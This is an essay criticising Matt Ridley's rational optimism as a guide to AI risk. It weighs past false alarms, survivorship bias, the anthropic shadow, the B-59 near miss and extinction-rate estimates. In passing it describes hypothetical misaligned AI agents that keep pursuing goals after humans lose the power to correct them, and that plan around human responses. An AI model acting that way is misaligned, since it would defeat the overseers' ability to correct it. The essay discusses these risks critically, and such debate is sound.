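# Criticisms of Matt Ridley's rational optimism as a guide to AI risk

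## Ridley's reasons for not fearing AI

Matt Ridley (born 1958) is a British science writer, trained as a zoologist, who is best known for *The Rational Optimist* (2010). He chaired the bank Northern Rock from 2004 until October 2007, just after a run on the bank, and sat in the House of Lords as a Conservative from 2013 to 2021. His thesis in the book is that people prosper through exchange, because trade lets them specialise and lets ideas from different people combine into new ones. According to the summary by its publisher, 4th Estate, 99 per cent of the more than six billion people then alive were better fed, sheltered and protected against disease than their Stone Age ancestors. Rational optimism is the outlook Ridley drew from this, that exchange and innovation have steadily improved human life and will probably continue to do so.

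Ridley has extended that outlook to artificial intelligence, which he does not expect to end in disaster. Others fear that it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes the popular form of this fear as an artificial superintelligence that could "break containment and destroy humanity". A more exact version concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps and act on computers or the world with little supervision. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. The worry is that a very capable, misaligned agent would keep pursuing its goal after people had lost the power to correct it.

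Ridley's reasons for not fearing AI come mostly from economic history and evolutionary biology. He made the historical argument most concisely in a speech in which he did not mention AI.

### The Munk Debate statement

On 6 November 2015, at the Munk Debate in Toronto, Ridley and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that "humanity's best days lie ahead", against the writers Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. In his opening statement, Ridley listed eleven threats from his youth: the population explosion, famine, cancer from pesticides, advancing deserts, the end of oil, the loss of the rainforests, acid rain, bird flu, the hole in the ozone layer, falling sperm counts and nuclear winter. About a decade after leaving school, he concluded that each "had either been a false alarm or had been greatly exaggerated". He also said that life had improved, with child mortality down by two thirds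 in 50 years and malaria deaths down by 60 per cent in 15.

This is the track-record argument, the inference that a new warning of disaster is probably wrong because earlier warnings were wrong. Ridley had also used it in the book. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, he describes how the biologist Paul Ehrlich dismissed as fantasy the idea that India would ever feed itself. Ehrlich's book came out in the year India issued a stamp to celebrate its wheat revolution, and by 1974 the country was a net exporter of wheat.

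Ridley told the Toronto audience that his optimism "isn't just based on extrapolating the past" but also on why things had improved. He credited innovation, which he said comes from "the meeting and mating of ideas" and will not run out, because people can recombine ideas in endless ways. His example was the electronic cigarette, which the Chinese inventor Hon Lik made by combining chemistry and electronics.

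The causal claim matters more for AI than the list of failed prophecies, because a cause can apply to a case without precedent. But it supports less than Ridley needs. It explains why new inventions keep coming and why people have, on the whole, gained from them. It does not assure us that any particular invention will turn out well, including AI, which is a product of the process he praises.

Ridley himself raised the objection that he was like a man who falls from a skyscraper and shouts "so far so good" as he passes the second floor. He thought the comparison was wrong, because every generation believes that it stands at a turning point, with a good past behind it and a bleak future ahead. He quoted the Victorian historian Lord Macaulay, who granted that nobody can strictly prove this belief wrong but observed that earlier generations had said the same "with just as much apparent reason".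 Ridley called the belief that one's own generation is special "a strange form of narcissism".

Macaulay's remark is an incomplete answer to the falling man, who also has a perfect record until he lands. Anyone who warned him at the twentieth floor would have looked foolish when he passed the tenth unharmed. But the people who warn him can see the pavement, which his record so far gives no sign of. The remark therefore works well against general pessimism and less well against someone who names a cause of disaster, as people worried about misaligned agents try to do. Ridley could fairly reply that several of his eleven threats also had a specific cause. Population outgrowing food supply is a very clear mechanism, yet the famines Ehrlich expected in India did not happen.

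### Statements on AI, 2014 to 2025

For several years Ridley treated AI mainly as a question about jobs. In a March 2014 column for *The Times*, he described technologists in Silicon Valley who believed in the "singularity", the moment when computers become so good at improving themselves that the process runs away. He heard them worrying about mass unemployment. He answered that tractors and looms had destroyed old work and created more and better work. If androids did take over every job, so that people were not needed "even as politicians", he asked what the problem would be, since people work in order to consume. He wrote that, of all the bad things that might happen, "hyperproductive new robots are the least of our worries".

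In another *Times* column on robots and jobs, Ridley applied the track-record argument to machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1949 of a cruel industrial revolution driven by computers, and in 1964 a panel that included the Nobel laureates Linus Pauling and Gunnar Myrdal had warned of nearly unlimited output with little need for human labour. Ridley called the idea a "hoary old myth". The comparison is informative about employment, because there are two centuries of automation to draw on, but it does not address misalignment. The androids in the 2014 column run everything, including the government, and still supply human wants. Ridley assumed they would do so, although this is the point in dispute.

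Ridley first gave a more theoretical account in 2015, when the website Edge asked a large group of writers and scientists what they thought about machines that think. In *Among The Machines, Not Within The Machines*, Ridley (2015) answered that everyone was still missing the point, because human intelligence owes its power to networks. Thousands of people contribute to making a pencil, and none of them knows how to make one. He argued that Neanderthals had huge brains but remained rare hunter-gatherers because they did not exchange and specialise. Computers had likewise disappointed as single machines, and remarkable things began once the Internet connected them. He concluded that machine intelligence would make the most difference "among the machines", and suggested that blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, might lead to its most radical forms.

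Ridley was explaining where the power of intelligence comes from and drew no conclusion about safety, but his explanation fits poorly with what he later said about safety. He wrote that exchange had turned humanity into a "world-dominating technium". By his account, then, one species came to dominate the rest because its members cooperated. If AI agents traded and specialised among themselves, the same theory would predict a great gain in their collective power.

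He returned to jobs on New Year's Day 2018 in a *Times* column headlined *No need to fear the rise of the machines*. Ridley recounted that in the early 1960s John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected computers gradually to replace people, while Wiener and J. C. R. Licklider expected them to augment people. Licklider compared the future partnership to that of fig trees and the wasps that live with them. Ridley thought Licklider had been right and would be right again. His smartphone, which recognised his family's faces and guided him around traffic, was "my symbiont, not my nemesis", and at a Microsoft laboratory he had watched software outline an organ on medical scans in seconds, a task that takes a radiologist hours. He also did not expect people to lose out as machines did more. The share of life an average Briton spends at work had fallen from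 about 25 per cent to about 10 per cent in a century, which he took as a sign that society shares out the gains from automation.

Ridley did see a danger in half-finished automation. A driver dozing at 70 miles an hour might have to take back control in a snowstorm, and he compared this to the 2009 Air France crash, in which pilots used to autopilot suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. This danger arises when people rely on a machine that then hands back control. He did not discuss the separate problem of a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal.

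Ridley also sat on the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence from 29 June 2017 to 13 March 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Viscount Ridley*. The committee's report, published that April, urged Britain to put ethics at the centre of AI's development and use, according to UK Parliament's official notice, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*. In a column the same day, Ridley named the handling of personal data as the biggest ethical challenge. He was not greatly worried about job losses, because he argued that automation had always led to more employment, or about inequality, because he said smartphones had reached rich and poor alike. He also ruled out the threat of a machine like Hal, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew to stop them switching it off.

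Ridley offered no comparable evidence about Hal. He quoted a warning from the physicist Max Tegmark, "We only have one shot at this", as an example of "the usual dystopian worries" and moved on to privacy. He came closest to giving a reason earlier in the column, when he remarked that the excitement at the time was over specialised applications and "not general intelligence", but that reason holds only while AI systems stay specialised.

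The newer AI systems that generate text and images somewhat unsettled Ridley. In an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded on 16 September 2024, he said they sometimes make things up, and that the next generation of systems may learn from those inventions as if they were facts, which could create a "compound runaway misinformation machine". He said of a technological "death spiral", "I doubt it, I'm still an optimist but it's possible." He also admitted that he had been "too starry eyed" about social media. He had expected it to help people see one another's point of view, but he thought it had made polarisation worse. His own hopeful forecast about a new information technology had therefore failed, and social media is more similar to AI than acid rain is.

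Ridley also accepts that science can go badly wrong. In *Viral* (2021), he and the molecular biologist Alina Chan judged it more likely than not that the virus behind Covid-19 came out of a laboratory, and by 2024 he called this "almost certain". The virus's origin is still in dispute, but Ridley's view implies that a research accident can kill millions of people around the world.

Ridley worries more about people who block innovation than about AI. In the Hoover interview he spoke of a "growing pessimism" about how much progress people would prevent, and he blamed bad policy and excessive regulation well ahead of AI. He plans a book on the subject, with the working title *The Rational Pessimist*, which he described over breakfast in early 2025 to Stephen McBride, co-founder of the Rational Optimist Society, of which Ridley is honorary founder. In McBride's write-up, *Breakfast with the godfather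 of Rational Optimism*, Ridley says that a world ten times richer is possible by 2100 but that "we'll sabotage ourselves before we get there". The examples are nuclear reactors and medicines that red tape has made too expensive. He thought AI overrated for the next five years and underrated for the next fifteen. He also agreed with "almost every word" of a speech in Paris in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety.

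Ridley took the opposite view of geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, at the same breakfast: "Too much chance of unintended consequences when we know so little." People who worry about AI say much the same about AI. Ridley evidently accepts ignorance and irreversibility as reasons for caution about some technologies, so he needs a specific reason to reject them for AI.

### "It's not it. It's them"

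Ridley gave a reason for not fearing AI in June 2026, at the annual conference of the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship in London. The fullest account is Quantum Zeitgeist's *Ridley: We're using the wrong pronouns for AI*, a warmly approving article by a reporter who was there. It quotes only a few of his phrases on AI: "We're using the wrong pronoun", "It's not it. It's them", and a forecast of "a whole ecosystem of different species of AI". In the reporter's paraphrase, he said that many species, from viruses to great white sharks, are already trying to kill us, and that none of them wins because each has to contend with all the others.

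Much of the rest is the reporter's elaboration, including the article's strongest claim, that more AIs and fiercer competition between them make it harder for any one AI to dominate. Quantum Zeitgeist also compares this rivalry to the evolutionary arms races in Ridley's 1993 book *The Red Queen*, suggesting that it would keep every system improving, but adds that the panel had no time to explain this.

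*How we'll prevent an AI apocalypse*, McBride's podcast notice for the Rational Optimist Society, quotes a second slogan as Ridley's "one-line thesis", "Use an AI to catch an AI". According to McBride's summary of the interview, hostile agents from computer viruses to coronaviruses are always trying to take over, and they fail because they have to compete for the same resources.

Together these statements form the ecosystem argument, Ridley's claim that many competing AI systems will hold one another in check, as species do. The analogy has changed since 2018, when it was a wasp and a fig tree that need each other. The two slogans also describe different safeguards. In an ecosystem, nobody intends the balance, and the competitors have no duty to protect bystanders. Using one AI to catch another requires someone who can direct the first AI, and that AI must do what the person intends. The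 second safeguard therefore depends on at least some AI systems being aligned. Experiments can partly answer whether AI agents restrain one another or work together.

### The critics

Critics object to this kind of reasoning on three grounds. They argue that past false alarms reveal little about a technology without precedent, because the conclusion depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. They also point to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be observed. If a civilisation had destroyed itself, no one would be left to cite its earlier false alarms as reassurance. Finally, they argue that AI agents differ from threshing machines and sharks in ways that invalidate Ridley's comparisons.

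Few of these critics name Ridley when they write about AI, and those who do name him have mostly been discussing his book. The historian Felipe Fernandez-Armesto, reviewing it for *Literary Review*, called optimists "gamblers who sometimes get lucky breaks" and brought up Northern Rock, and Bill Gates thought the book played down global catastrophes. Other critics target the New Optimists, a label for writers such as Pinker, Hans Rosling and Ridley who argue from long-run data that the world is getting better. Pinker has lately joined the debate over AI more directly than Ridley. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), addressed to a blogger who writes about AI risk, he accepted that the dangers of AI are real but warned that "doomerism may be counterproductive". Two months later, he discussed the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).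 Many of the strongest arguments against Ridley's position come from people who were responding to neither man, but to the general inference from a good past to a safe future.

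## What past false alarms can show about AI

Ridley and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates disagreed about AI in print as early as November 2010. In the *Wall Street Journal*, Gates (2010) credited *The Rational Optimist* with showing how often people had wrongly predicted a bleak future, but complained that Ridley had tested his optimism on only two present-day problems, African development and climate change. Gates wrote that "some would put super-intelligent computers on that list" of omitted problems. His own list had bioterrorism and pandemics, which he called the only threats he could foresee that might kill more than a billion people. He was therefore passing on a worry about AI that he did not share at the time.

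Ridley (2010) replied in the same newspaper with *Matt Ridley on Where Progress Comes From*. He allowed that Gates might be right to worry about computers and pandemics, but said he had "yet to be persuaded that either is more than a small risk". He gave no reason for either judgement. He explained that he had chosen Africa and climate change because sceptical audiences raised them most often. This is a sensible way to pick topics for a book, but not a way to identify the largest dangers.

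### The pandemic as a test

Ridley gave his reasons for discounting pandemics two years later in a *Wired* article, *A history of failed predictions of doom* (Ridley, 2012), which listed several disease scares. The World Health Organization had forecast at least two million deaths from bird flu in 2005, and about 200 people died. Sars killed 774. He argued that viruses which spread by casual contact have to be mild, because their victims must stay well enough to go out and infect others, and that medicine was getting better at sequencing new viruses and devising vaccines. He wrote that a new global pandemic was "growing less likely, not more".

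Ridley changed his mind in early March 2020, sooner than many people did. In an article that the John Locke Foundation excerpted at length, he described himself as "an obsessive and serial debunker of false alarms" and said that this one was, or could become, a real wolf. On 21 March, in The Spectator's *Like nothing we've known* (2020), he admitted that until that year he had thought such a pandemic could no longer happen, and that he and many others had been "badly wrong". He wrote that the failure of Sars, Ebola, swine flu and others to do worse had "left us complacent", when humanity had been playing "epidemiological Russian roulette all along".

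The roulette comparison shows when a good record is reassuring. Each harmless click is some evidence that the gun is empty if nobody knows whether it is loaded, but not if everybody knows there is a bullet in it. Biologists already knew in 2012 that new viruses can kill on a huge scale, so the scares that came to nothing should have reassured Ridley much less than they did. People still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so the record of false alarms is some evidence against the danger, but it cannot settle the disagreement.

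Covid-19 shows that a run of false alarms can mislead a well-informed person about the next alarm of the same kind, but it does not show that AI is dangerous. Ridley's first reason for taking the virus seriously was that "lethal plagues have a long track record", and a takeover by AI has no track record. The pandemic also gave some support to his general faith in innovation, which would have been a better guide to vaccines than the pessimism in his *Spectator* article. In it, he was shocked at how little vaccine development had improved and quoted a warning that it took decades, but the first Covid vaccines were in use that December.

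In the same article, Ridley wrote that too much precaution usually does more harm than good, but not against "threats that can explode exponentially from small beginnings". An AI system that could copy or improve itself would be such a threat, but Ridley has not treated AI that way. In *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI* (2023), he complained of a "moral panic" about AI while hardly anyone discussed regulating risky virus research. He may well be right that virology is the greater danger, but a smaller danger can still deserve precaution. He has also returned to a low estimate for pandemics. In *Is another pandemic really inevitable?*, he described the chances of another like Covid as "small".

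### Alarms that faded because people acted

In discussing the chapter on Africa, Gates asked whether things "always just happen to work out" or whether good results depend partly on people "taking action to prevent and solve problems". The same question applies to Ridley's false alarms. If a danger faded because people heeded the warning, that outcome is a poor reason to ignore the next warning.

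The ozone layer is the clearest case. As Scientific American's *Whatever happened to the ozone hole, acid rain and DDT?* recounts, three scientists warned in the 1970s about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. CFCs break down in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. After researchers found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs. Emissions of ozone-depleting substances then fell by more than 99 per cent, according to Scientific American's *The World Solved Acid Rain. We Can Also Solve Climate Change*.

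Ridley disputes this history. He wrote in 2012 that the hole stopped growing before the ban took effect and did not shrink afterwards. His 2014 article *Serial hyperbole does the environmental movement no favours* cited a report that CFCs might account for less than 40 per cent of the damage. He also pointed out that the hole exposed the far south of Patagonia to only about 12 per cent more ultraviolet light than expected, and that the blind rabbits and salmon in stories from the 1980s never existed. He is right that some people exaggerated the harm. But the treaty's benefit is the difference between today's ozone layer and the one we would have if CFC emissions had kept rising, and the size of the hole in any one spring does not measure that. *Earth 2020*, a collection of essays on the environment, attributes the hole to chlorine from CFCs and calls the world's response "swift and extremely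 effective".

Ridley has a better case on acid rain. A ten-year study for the US government, involving some 700 scientists, reported in 1990 that it had found no general decline of American and Canadian forests due to acid rain. European forests grew throughout the decade in which journalists declared them dead. If there was no mass die-off, cuts in pollution cannot have reversed one. So the objection removes some alarms from Ridley's list but not others.

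One of the alarms it removes is urban smog. *Life* magazine predicted in 1970 that city dwellers would need gas masks within a decade. In his 2012 article, Ridley himself says that the air got cleaner instead, "driven partly by regulation and partly by innovation". The climate scientist Ken Caldeira, whom Gates consulted for his review, had complained that Ridley celebrated America's cleaner air in the book without crediting the regulations behind it.

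Innovation is also a form of action, and the plant breeders whose wheat helped India to feed itself worked on hunger because they took it seriously. Their counterparts in AI are the researchers who try to keep AI systems under human control, and someone who credits innovation with humanity's past escapes from disaster has good reason to support that research. The remaining dispute is over how much economic harm to accept for the sake of precaution. Ridley granted in his ozone column that acting on dubious evidence "might be all right" if it does little economic harm, and he noted that only a few companies made CFCs and that substitutes existed. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems too, but those systems have no substitute. By Ridley's test, a permanent ban on advanced AI would be hard to justify on doubtful evidence, but it would be much easier to justify requiring companies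 to test a system before release.

### Warnings that came true

Some warnings that people now laugh at were accurate. The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, points out that machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee houses bred revolution and books weakened the habit of memorising long poems. algon33 does not name Ridley, and thinks the benefits outweighed these losses. Some of the other examples are doubtful, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. None of the harms came close to extinction, so they lend little direct support to fears of an AI takeover. But they do show that calling a warning a "false alarm" can confuse whether the predicted harm happened with whether the change was worth it.

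Ridley's way of scoring predictions can also count a real disaster as an exaggerated threat. His 2012 catalogue of failed apocalypses includes AIDS, though he agreed that the disease deserved serious alarm and that the feared epidemic did arrive in Africa. AIDS has killed more than 40 million people. The prediction that failed was Oprah Winfrey's extreme claim in 1987 that one in five heterosexuals could be dead by 1990. Almost any disaster could be listed on these grounds, because somebody has nearly always predicted worse.

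Ridley himself has complained that a warning he considers correct might be remembered as false. The astronomer Martin Rees bet Steven Pinker that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties by the end of 2020. In *Wuhan wager*, Ridley (2024) expected Rees to have to pay $400 but thought this would be the wrong result, because he believes Covid came from a laboratory, which would make Rees's warning correct.

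### Which past cases resemble AI

The track-record argument depends entirely on which past cases a new threat is compared with, as Ridley's two views of pandemics show. In 2012 he compared new viruses with the scares since 1976 and concluded that there was little to fear. In 2020 he compared the coronavirus with the plague of Justinian, the Black Death, the influenza of 1918 and HIV, and concluded that there was much to fear. All these cases were available to him both times. He changed his comparison because the coronavirus crossed borders fast, left most carriers well enough to mix with other people and killed about 1 per cent of those it infected.

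People who use the track-record argument about AI often choose much looser comparisons. algon33 mentions that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, likened fears of AI doom to fears about coffee, and that the blogger Scott Alexander criticised this kind of argument. One false alarm shows only that people sometimes worry needlessly. To estimate a probability from such cases, we would also have to count the dangers that people noticed too late, such as leaded petrol. Ridley lists only alarms, so we cannot use his lists to work out how often people were wrongly complacent. He does describe one man who made both errors. Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher whose work inspired Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, was so sure that industrial chemicals were causing lung cancer that he denied smoking was a major factor.

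Another difficulty is that most of the threats Ridley lists were shortages, pollutants or germs, which could not anticipate people's responses and plan around them. People fear that a misaligned AI agent could. That fear may be wrong, but the history of acid rain provides very little evidence either way.

We could also ask how often this particular group of forecasters has been right, as Dylan Matthews (2026) does in *The AI people have been right a lot*, which doesn't mention Ridley. As a journalist in 2015, Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do good as efficiently as possible, and wrote an article criticising their preoccupation with AI. He now thinks it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong to dismiss the subject. He cites a 2024 report by Leopold Aschenbrenner that projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. By April 2026,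 spending was on course for $650–700 billion. Two other forecasters he trusts, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, did well at predicting what AI would do in 2025, and their main error was underestimating AI companies' revenue.

These forecasts were about progress and money, not catastrophe, and someone who correctly predicts how fast a technology will improve can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. Matthews also works for a funder of AI safety research, and he picked his examples with hindsight, much as Ridley did. Still, his essay weakens a common argument for dismissing the danger, that the people worried about AI do not understand where the technology is going. By the standard Ridley applies to Paul Ehrlich, they deserve to be heard.

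### Eleven false alarms in numbers

The following calculation, which is an illustration and not any critic's own argument, shows how much reassurance Ridley's record could provide at best. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that an event will happen next time from how often it has happened so far. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If all eleven threats in Ridley's 2015 speech were false alarms, *s* is 0 and *n* is 11, so the estimated chance that a twelfth alarm is real is 1/13, or about 8 per cent.

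A figure of 8 per cent would be reassuring for an alarm about the price of tin, but it is terrible for one about human extinction. It would take 98 false alarms in a row to bring it down to 1 per cent. But 8 per cent is not a credible estimate for AI, because the rule rests on two assumptions that fail in this case.

The rule assumes a uniform prior, meaning that before looking at any cases we consider every possible rate of true alarms, from none to all, equally likely. With only eleven cases, the choice of prior strongly affects the answer. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, halves it to about 4 per cent.

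The rule also works only if the alarms are interchangeable, and a warning about sperm counts is not interchangeable with one about machines that outthink us. Counting just the ozone hole as a true alarm would double the result, to 2/13 or about 15 per cent. Ridley also did not choose his eleven alarms at random, and a list of alarms chosen because they failed will contain no true ones, however often alarms turn out to be true. A 2011 review of his book on the blog Bayesian Investor compared him to "a lawyer" who directs the reader to the most favourable evidence.

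If each of eleven independent warnings had carried a real 5 per cent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 57 per cent chance that none came true. The record of failed warnings is therefore weak evidence against someone who puts the risk from AI at 5 per cent, but much stronger evidence against people who are certain. Ehrlich gave no odds on famine and wrote that "nothing can prevent" a large rise in the world's death rate. His example should trouble anyone who is equally sure that AI will kill everyone.

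### The claim to be an exception

Ridley's best reply, which he took from Macaulay, is that every generation believes its own danger is the exception. The essayist Freddie deBoer makes the same point about AI in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, without mentioning Ridley. He writes that people who predict the end times always explain that they are right where everyone before them was wrong, and that their predecessors believed the same about themselves.

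Macaulay's reply should make us suspicious of anyone who answers the track-record argument just by saying that AI is different. But he was talking about people who expected living standards to stop rising, a much milder fear than extinction. Ridley's 2012 article likewise groups economists and ecologists with the Millerites, who expected the world to end in 1843, even though the Millerites relied on scripture.

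Fears about technology also have a shorter history than "every generation" implies. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) dates the first popular one to the years just after the First World War, when writers across the West began to fear that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Civilisation survived, but the fear had good grounds, since a second and deadlier war followed.

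Ridley's response to Covid-19 is the best evidence that people can have good reason to call a new alarm an exception. In March 2020, after decades of debunking alarms, he announced that this one was different, and he was right. He gave reasons that others could check: the precedents, the lack of immunity to a new virus, the speed of its spread and the growth of international travel. People who worry about AI can offer reasons of the same kind about how AI agents behave and how quickly software spreads, but they cannot offer a precedent. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against climate science, quotes a milder version of Ridley's position, in which past failures do not make every new prediction wrong but "should encourage scepticism". That is fair, provided the sceptic then examines the reasons for the new prediction.

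## Survivorship and near misses in the historical record

Ridley bases his optimism on long-run improvements in human life as well as on failed prophecies. In *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* (Palladium, 2020), the economist Adam Salisbury, who had worked on AI governance at Oxford, accepts that these improvements are real. Over 200 years, child mortality fell from 43 to 4 per cent and literacy rose from 12 to 85 per cent. He objects that these figures describe only what happened, when we also need to know how badly things could have gone. His main target is Pinker, and he names Ridley once, among several commentators who had taken up New Optimism.

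On 8 November 1939, fog made Hitler end a speech in a Munich beer hall early to catch a train. Thirteen minutes after he finished, a bomb exploded near where he had stood. On a clear night it would probably have killed him. Salisbury uses this example to show how much can depend on an accident, and therefore imagines all the ways a century could have gone as a bell curve, ranked from worst to best, with ordinary outcomes in the middle. In the 17th century the curve had short tails, because nobody had weapons that could turn the Thirty Years' War into a threat to the whole species. In the 20th century most of the curve moved towards better outcomes, but after the first nuclear test in July 1945 it also had a "grim left tail" of unprecedented catastrophes.

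Salisbury drew these curves by hand, so they cannot be used to estimate the risk, but they show that ordinary life can improve while the worst possible outcome gets worse. Child mortality would have fallen in the same way whether the chance of nuclear war was one in ten or one in a million, so its fall is not evidence about that chance.

Nuclear winter, one of the eleven supposed false alarms in Ridley's Munk Debate statement, belongs in this tail. It is the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Scientists warned of what would happen after such a war, which has not occurred, so the absence of a nuclear winter does not count against them. Ridley could still argue that they exaggerated the cooling, but he would need evidence about smoke and climate.

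### The submarine B-59

Salisbury's main example of a near miss comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. In his telling, the captain of a Soviet submarine, Valentin Savitsky, voted to fire a nuclear warhead at Florida, the political officer agreed, and only the refusal of a third officer, Vasily Arkhipov, prevented a probable nuclear war.

Some of this is wrong. The National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, describes the weapon as a nuclear torpedo that Savitsky could have used against the American forces hunting his submarine, B-59, so Florida was not the target. Witnesses also disagree about what happened. In the Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, describes hours of explosions around the hull, with men fainting in the heat and bad air. Savitsky could not contact Moscow,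 thought that war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Orlov says Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface, but he does not mention a vote.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, according to the National Security Archive. In his account, Savitsky mistook the Americans' aggressive signalling for an attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared. A signalling officer and his equipment slowed Savitsky's way down the conning tower. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

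In both versions, a captain who thought he might be at war called for a nuclear weapon, which supports most of Salisbury's argument. But Salisbury overstates it when he says that New Optimism's prosperous world rests on the temperament of one officer. Two other officers had to confirm any order to fire, according to a news account hosted by the National Security Archive, and a torpedo fired at a warship might not have led to all-out war. An optimist could fairly say that a safeguard worked, although a blocked stairway also helped, according to Ketov.

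The Soviet navy kept the incident secret until a journalist reported it in 1995. Anyone writing a history of the Cold War in 1990 would have left it out, and there may be other near misses we still do not know about.

Salisbury argues that new technologies are making extreme catastrophes more likely. AI might help one nuclear power find another's submarines, which could tempt it to strike first. He also argues that misaligned machines as capable as people would compete with us for resources, and he thinks natural selection shows that the less intelligent species usually loses such contests. He calls building them a possible "terminal Darwinian mistake". The near miss on the submarine B-59 doesn't support this second argument, because it involved existing weapons and an order that a captain gave, while the argument about misaligned machines depends on a prediction of how they will behave.

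### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

The historical record can include near misses such as the one on B-59, but not a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to describe it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this leads us to underestimate how often catastrophes happen, an effect it calls the anthropic shadow. For example, geologists could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the past million years, because no humans would be alive to look for it.

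Ćirković and colleagues' simplest model concerns a supervolcano. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an eruption in some period, and a 10 per cent chance that intelligent life survives one. Among 200 such planets, 100 have an eruption and 10 of those keep their inhabitants, so 110 planets are still inhabited. Only 10 of the 110, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. If no one could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we could then learn nothing about the risk from history.

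The Cold Button Issues post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies survivorship bias to failed predictions of doom. It argues that we can only ever notice that a prophet of extinction was wrong, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job". The post responds to Ryan Briggs, who had compared warnings about AI with religious prophecies, but its argument would apply equally to Ridley's lists of failed predictions.

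Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this reasoning ignores the evidence from our survival. Suppose a planet's inhabitants have lasted eleven periods and found one eruption. Their chance of lasting that long would have been about 1 in 700 if the chance of an eruption were 50 per cent per period, but 39 per cent if it were one in eleven. Their survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that this evidence cancels the bias in the supervolcano model. With a long enough history, the observed rate is a good estimate of the true one.

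He compares the problem to tossing a coin in front of a dog that sometimes barks at heads. If the dog stays quiet, there were probably few heads. But someone who has already counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. Similarly, a Martian who knew the Earth's history and had never been at risk should estimate the same rate of eruptions as we do.

Thomas's argument is convincing, although he admits that it depends on disputed choices about how to reason from one's own existence. It rebuts the joke about doomsday preachers, because if such preachers were usually right, we would probably not be alive to observe it. Salisbury's argument survives because it relies on a disaster that people narrowly avoided and could later describe.

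### Surviving nature and surviving technology

A long history of survival can put a firm limit on some risks. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a constant yearly extinction rate *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so they treat any higher rate as practically ruled out. If we reject rates that give less than a one in ten chance of surviving this long, the limit falls to 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

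Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked for survivorship bias. If extinction were very common, the few species that survived long enough to study their own past would mostly have developed science quickly and would have a short history, but humans have a long one. The bias becomes severe only if science almost always takes a very long time to develop, which they think implausible. Their limits on the extinction rate are also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and with the survival of *Homo erectus* for 1.7 million years.

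These limits cover only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over that time, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Our ancestors did not live alongside nuclear weapons or AI agents, so their survival is not evidence of how dangerous either is. The paper does not make this calculation, but applying the same one in ten standard to the eighty years since the first nuclear weapons rules out only yearly risks above about 1 in 35. For a technology that has existed for five years, the standard rules out only risks above about 37 per cent a year.

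The few figures that exist for man-made risks are guesses. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, Kennedy's odds would put the extinction risk for 1962 at more than four times their highest limit for natural extinction risk. Even as guesses, these numbers show how easily a man-made risk could exceed the natural ones.

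### Eighty years without a catastrophe

To help judge how much reassurance we should take from the eighty years themselves, the table gives the chance of getting through them without a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, at three constant levels of risk. It also shows what each level would mean for the next century.

| Yearly risk | Chance of eighty years without a catastrophe | Chance of at least one in the next hundred years |
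| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.02% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |

Eighty years without a catastrophe are good evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, but they are only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent. Someone who first thought those two levels equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 67 per cent. That leaves about a one in three chance that the risk is 1 per cent a year, which would make a catastrophe in the next century more likely than not.

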